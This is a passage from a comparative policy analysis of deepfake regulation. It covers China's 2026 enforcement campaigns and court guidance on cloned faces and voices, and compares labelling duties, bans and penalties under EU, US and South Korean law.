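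He also cites a survey conducted a month after the rules took effect, in which 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels worked as a warning. The secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee ran the survey. The committee also wrote the practical labelling guides, so it was in effect assessing its own work.

These are all official figures, and they count only labels, so the 220 million notices could cover nearly all the synthetic content on the platforms or only a small part of it. To estimate the compliance rate, researchers would have to post a known set of synthetic clips on each platform, some with the metadata removed, and record how many received a label.

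### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC began the year by acting against people who post unlabelled material. On 12 February it published what it called typical cases, which Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) describes as investigations into the spread of AI-generated content without mandatory labels. The law firm Merits & Tree, in its digest for that month, lists the action under false information without AI labels, so the missing label was only part of the complaint. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) appears on a page that links to a story apparently about the same action, with a headline reporting that 13,421 accounts were penalised.

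In April the CAC found that the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng, all products of Douyin's owner ByteDance, had not properly labelled synthetic content. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), local officials summoned the companies for talks, ordered corrections, issued warnings and had the people responsible punished, but the report mentions no fine.

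The notice cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labelling Measures. It does not cite the Provisions, even though the duty to label comes from them, but it introduces the list with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. A practical explanation is that the Provisions leave penalties to other laws, and the Labelling Measures are what Yu calls a "normative document", which ranks below the Provisions. But under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, where no statute sets a penalty, officials may issue a warning, publicly criticise the provider, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. These powers restore much of what the CAC cut from the 2022 draft, apart from the fine, and they match the warnings and corrections of April.

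A national campaign against the misuse of AI also began in April. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), from the state portal China.org.cn, reports the results of the first phase, which the CAC announced on 6 July. Officials had removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents, and over six million items of content. They had also taken down nine open-source datasets and acted against more than 26,000 accounts. The targets included weak content filters, deliberately corrupted training data, faulty labels and services that had skipped their filing. The summary does not cite a law for any of these breaches.

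The second phase concentrated on false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) puts its results by 2 September at 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC's published examples included accounts that had impersonated public figures with swapped faces and cloned voices. As legal background, Xinhua mentions the Interim Measures and the Labelling Measures, but again not the Provisions.

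The totals show a great deal of activity, but they are a poor guide to how well the labelling rules work. Neither phase's figures separate cases of missing labels from those involving pornography or unfiled chatbots. A rise in removals could also reflect better detection, more synthetic content or pressure to meet campaign targets.

### Cloned faces and voices in court

None of this compensates people for having their face or voice copied. Compensation remains a matter for the courts, which had been working out the rules case by case. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court held that recreating a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe their rights. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes the case as the country's first on AI-generated voices.

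On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance for judges on disputes involving AI. The court's summary, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), notes that China has no dedicated AI law and that the guidance is based on existing statutes, including the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Provisions, which are a departmental rule, are not among the statutes named in the summary.

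Article 4 deals with copying a person. In China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), a court official explains that someone who uses AI to turn another person's name or likeness into a recognisable digital figure, and then uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights. For voices, the official describes the infringement as training on someone's speech without consent and generating a recognisable imitation, and does not mention publication. If publication is not required, a cloned voice used in a single phone call would count, although it might not "mislead the public" under Article 17 of the Provisions. Making the copy say or do things that lower the person's standing also damages their reputation. According to the court's account of the drafting, the drafters added protection for the dead at the request of the court's judicial committee.

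The guidance also settles when a company has to pay for what its system generates. One court had found a provider not liable for a chatbot's invented statement, while another had held a provider responsible after its system made up a criminal accusation. Providers are now generally liable only if they are at fault. The Supreme People's Court explains that judges may borrow the Civil Code's notice-and-removal rule, under which a provider becomes liable if the injured person notifies it and it fails to act promptly, for instance by stopping the system from generating the material. A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce infringing content is also liable. This is more useful to the person in the photograph than the consent prompt in Article 14 of the Provisions, because a provider that ignores a complaint now risks damages.

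Article 8 addresses speed, which matters more than damages to many victims. China Youth Daily gives the example of a person whose face has been swapped into a sexual rumour. If waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair, the victim can ask for an injunction before trial, and the court can order both the user and the AI provider to act. The victim still has to find the fake and produce evidence of it, and by then other people may have copied it to platforms the order does not name.

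## How other countries' deepfake rules differ

The European Union, the United States and South Korea have all passed laws on deepfakes since 2019, but none has copied the Provisions. The EU and South Korea require labels on realistic synthetic media and mostly leave restrictions on what people may publish to other laws. The United States has no general federal labelling requirement. Instead, it punishes particular uses, mainly sexual images and, in some states, election deepfakes.

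### The EU: one duty for the maker of the tool, another for its user

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system must put a machine-readable mark on the images, sound, video and text it generates. The "deployer", the organisation or person using the system, must tell viewers when the result is a deepfake. In guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) confirms that the deployer's duty covers only professional use, so people who make clips for their own amusement don't have to label them. Under China's Provisions, the company behind the app adds both the mark and the label.

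The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone could wrongly take to be genuine or true. This is much narrower than deep synthesis, since it leaves out text and anything obviously unreal. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so an invented politician giving a speech can count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. The deployer has to consider the audience it can foresee, including children and others who are easier to fool, but not everyone to whom strangers might later forward the clip.

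A separate rule for text requires deployers to disclose that AI wrote or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text's substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The exceptions to the marking duty are harder to apply. Providers don't have to mark the results of "standard editing" or of changes that do not substantially alter the original. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, argued that these terms were too vague for modern cameras. Google's "Best Take" feature, for example, replaces a face in a group photograph with a better one of the same person from another shot. The Commission's guidelines now list face replacement among the changes that require a mark, and colour correction and noise removal among those that don't. Swapping a celebrity's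 face therefore requires a mark. Best Take is a less clear case because it replaces a face without changing who is in the picture, although the result shows a moment that never happened.

According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, notes that nobody has to go back and label content published before August. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the article, according to its *EU AI Act Update*.

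The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

Large platforms come under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent labels as one way to reduce the risks that deepfakes pose. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined about 153 million notices that platforms had filed under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million recorded removals and 19 million recorded demotions, while only 1.4 million recorded labels. These figures do not measure how often platforms label synthetic media, because the database covers decisions to restrict content, and a platform may have removed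 a synthetic video for an unrelated reason. They do suggest that platforms may remove a European user's clip even where the AI Act would have required only a label.

### The United States: particular harms and the First Amendment

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh and colleagues, 2026) records that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026. Its main federal law on deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including computer-made images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Act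 does not require labels or cover fakes that show a person fully clothed.

In the United States, election deepfakes have been regulated by the states. In 2019 Texas made it an offence to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election if the maker intended to deceive viewers and to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. California followed a month after the Texas law took effect, with a law that covered the 60 days before an election, allowed candidates to sue, and exempted satire and labelled material. More than two dozen states had election-deepfake laws by the end of 2025. The Diplomat reported in 2023 that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed stricter legislation because it believed existing libel and fraud laws already covered the abuses.

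Courts have since partly accepted that objection. The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, including much false speech. A law that targets speech for its content survives only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2024 California widened its election rules and required a label even on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a mock campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, sued. A federal judge suspended most of the law that October, noting that a label of the required size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. The same judge struck the law down in August 2025. He also rejected a companion law that made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

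Those rulings do not settle whether other states' laws are valid. In January 2025 a Minnesota judge declined to suspend that state's ban, partly because Kohls labelled his videos as parody and so faced little risk of prosecution under it. Courts may still uphold laws that are narrower than California's and target deliberate deception.

Rules addressed to AI companies may also be safer than rules addressed to speakers. California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and sound their systems generate. Providers must also offer users a visible label, which users may decline. It is the American rule closest to the embedded mark in the Provisions.

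### South Korea: a light labelling duty beside heavy criminal laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places its labelling duties on AI businesses. Under Article 31, a company offering a generative AI product or service must tell users in advance that it uses AI, and must indicate that the output is AI-generated. If the output is sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, the company must disclose that it is AI-generated in a way users can clearly recognise. For artistic or creative work, the company may give this notice in a way that does not spoil the work's display or enjoyment, and the EU makes a very similar allowance.

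Under the Korean Act, a film studio or video blogger who makes something with another company's AI tool is a user and has no labelling duty, while in the EU either would be a professional deployer with a duty to disclose. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A company can be fined directly for failing to give the advance notice, but if the output lacks a label, the ministry in charge must first order a correction and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

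South Korea uses older statutes to impose its severe penalties, which it reserves for election and sexual deepfakes. Since January 2024 its election law has banned realistic deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison. The ban covers even labelled deepfakes, which are lawful in campaigning at other times. Making a sexual deepfake without consent also carries up to seven years, and since late 2024 possessing or watching one has been a crime too.

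### The four systems side by side

| | China | EU | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must label | Providers; also platforms and people who post, under the 2025 Labelling Measures | Providers mark; professional deployers disclose | No general federal duty; large AI providers in California; speakers under some state election laws | Businesses offering AI products or services |
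| Content covered | Embedded marks on all synthetic content; visible labels where the public might be misled | Marks on synthetic content, except minor edits; disclosure of deepfakes and some public-interest text | Varies by law: intimate images, election material, or AI-made images, video and sound | All generative output, with clearer notice for realistic sound, images and video |
| Must users identify themselves? | Yes, before publishing | No | No | No |
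| Banned outright | Whatever other laws prohibit, and fake news | AI systems that make non-consensual intimate or child abuse material | Publishing non-consensual intimate images; some election deepfakes, by state | Sexual deepfakes; campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote |
| Main penalties | Left to other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of Article 50 | Up to two or three years in prison for intimate images; state penalties vary | Up to 30 million won under the AI Basic Act; up to seven years in prison for the banned deepfakes |

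China, the EU, the US and South Korea differ most over identity. Of the four, only China requires people to identify themselves before they can publish with these tools. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an EU mark should show how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. The US Supreme Court has long protected anonymous political speech. South Korea once required large websites to verify commenters' identities, but its Constitutional Court struck down that rule in 2012 and a similar one for election periods in 2021.

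The bans are harder to compare in a table because all four legal systems also prohibit speech through general laws, such as defamation law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) described the Chinese draft as "significantly more far-reaching than EU proposals" and quoted its list of forbidden content. The final text replaces the list with a reference to other laws, which still forbid much political speech that is lawful elsewhere.

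### One satirical clip under four laws

Suppose a student who is angry about a tax rise uses a face-swapping app to put the serving finance minister's face on a film character stuffing banknotes into a suitcase. The student posts the clip on social media without a label. It looks real, but most viewers would get the joke.

In China the clip would probably never appear. The app has to know who the student is, prompt the student to get the minister's consent and review the result. That duty to review gives the company a strong reason to delete the clip before an official objects. The Provisions make no exception for satire, and a label would not make the clip lawful if officials thought it harmed the minister's rights or the country's image. When the CAC published the rules, Quartz, a business news site, predicted an end to deepfakes that mock Xi Jinping as Winnie the Pooh.

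In the EU, the app's provider must embed a mark, but the student has no duty to add a label because he or she is not acting professionally. A satirical magazine that made the same clip would have to disclose that it is a deepfake. The Commission gives almost the same example, an altered image of a politician in a scene that mocks his policies, and treats it as a deepfake that still needs disclosure. If the satire is evident, the magazine may disclose this unobtrusively, but it breaches Article 50 if it discloses nothing. If the joke were so crude that nobody in the expected audience could take the clip for real, the clip would not count as a deepfake.

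American law would almost certainly protect the student. The clip is not intimate, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply. If the student posted it shortly before a Texas election, a prosecutor would still have to prove an intent to deceive, which is difficult with a joke. The minister's American counterpart could sue for defamation, but in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court refused damages to a public figure over a parody that no reasonable reader would have taken as fact. The student would face more risk if the clip were more believable.

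Outside the 90 days before an election, South Korea requires the app's operator, but not the student, to label the clip. If the student posts it as part of a campaign within those 90 days, it could be a crime even with a label. Korean officials have also acted against political satire under other rules. In February 2024 the communications standards commission had platforms block a video spliced together from a real speech so that President Yoon Suk Yeol appeared to confess to misrule.

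On paper, South Korea, a democracy, has the longest prison sentence aimed specifically at political deepfakes, but it applies only to campaigning and only for a short time. China's controls apply all year and take effect before anyone sees a clip.

### Was China first?

Virginia and Texas had deepfake laws before China did. Virginia extended its law on non-consensual sexual images to fabricated ones from 1 July 2019, and the Texas election law took effect that September. The CAC published its rules on online audio and video in November. The European Commission presented its AI Act, a broad AI law that included a deepfake labelling requirement, nine months before the CAC's 2022 draft, on 21 April 2021 (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

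The early American laws covered only sexual images and elections, and each applied in only one state. The duty the EU proposed took more than five years to take effect, by which time the Provisions had been in force for over three and a half years. China's 2019 rules required labels on synthetic sound and video nationwide before the EU proposed anything. Sheehan makes the more careful, and correct, claim that China was the first country to implement "detailed, binding regulations" on some of the most common uses of AI. Tech Monitor's *China is about to pass the world's most comprehensive law on deepfakes* likewise calls the law the most comprehensive, not the first.

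### Social stability, online freedom and protection from companies

Critics object to this breadth. In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, Hine and Floridi (2022) argued that the rules would make platforms more responsible for preserving social stability and could reduce online freedom. They saw the rules as a sign that the Communist Party was ready to protect itself against the particular threats of new technology. They were writing about the January 2022 draft, so their criticism does not account for later changes.

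After those changes, fewer services need a visible label, but the CAC kept the identity checks and content review that matter most for political speech and added the reference to the country's image. On balance, the criticism fits the final rules about as well as it fitted the draft.

That explanation accounts for only part of the text. A government interested solely in suppressing dissent would have little need to make apps tell users to get consent from the person whose face they are editing, or to protect personal information in training data. These duties address harms that people suffer from companies and from one another, including the sexual deepfakes that worry American and Korean legislators. Labels can even help satirists, as The Diplomat points out, because viewers who know that a clip is synthetic can enjoy the joke without being fooled. This helps little in China if the provider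 has already blocked the clip, but it is a good argument for labels elsewhere.

Sheehan reconciles the two views by finding that the rules give Chinese citizens "meaningful protection" from companies but not the same protection from the party-state. The algorithm registry, for example, mainly helps officials monitor companies. By contrast, a New York City directory that may have inspired it lists the algorithms of the city's own agencies so that residents can monitor their government. Identity checks may help victims find whoever made a sexual fake of them, but they also help the police track down people who mock officials.

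Foreign regulators can still study the parts of China's rules separately. In *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?*, Mollman (2023) quotes Graham Webster, who runs Stanford University's DigiChina project, as saying that "the world can learn from China's early and proactive attempt" despite the difference in political systems. The EU's rules support his view on one point, since they show that a government can require marks and labels without collecting users' names. The CAC's published counts cannot establish whether labels prevent deception.
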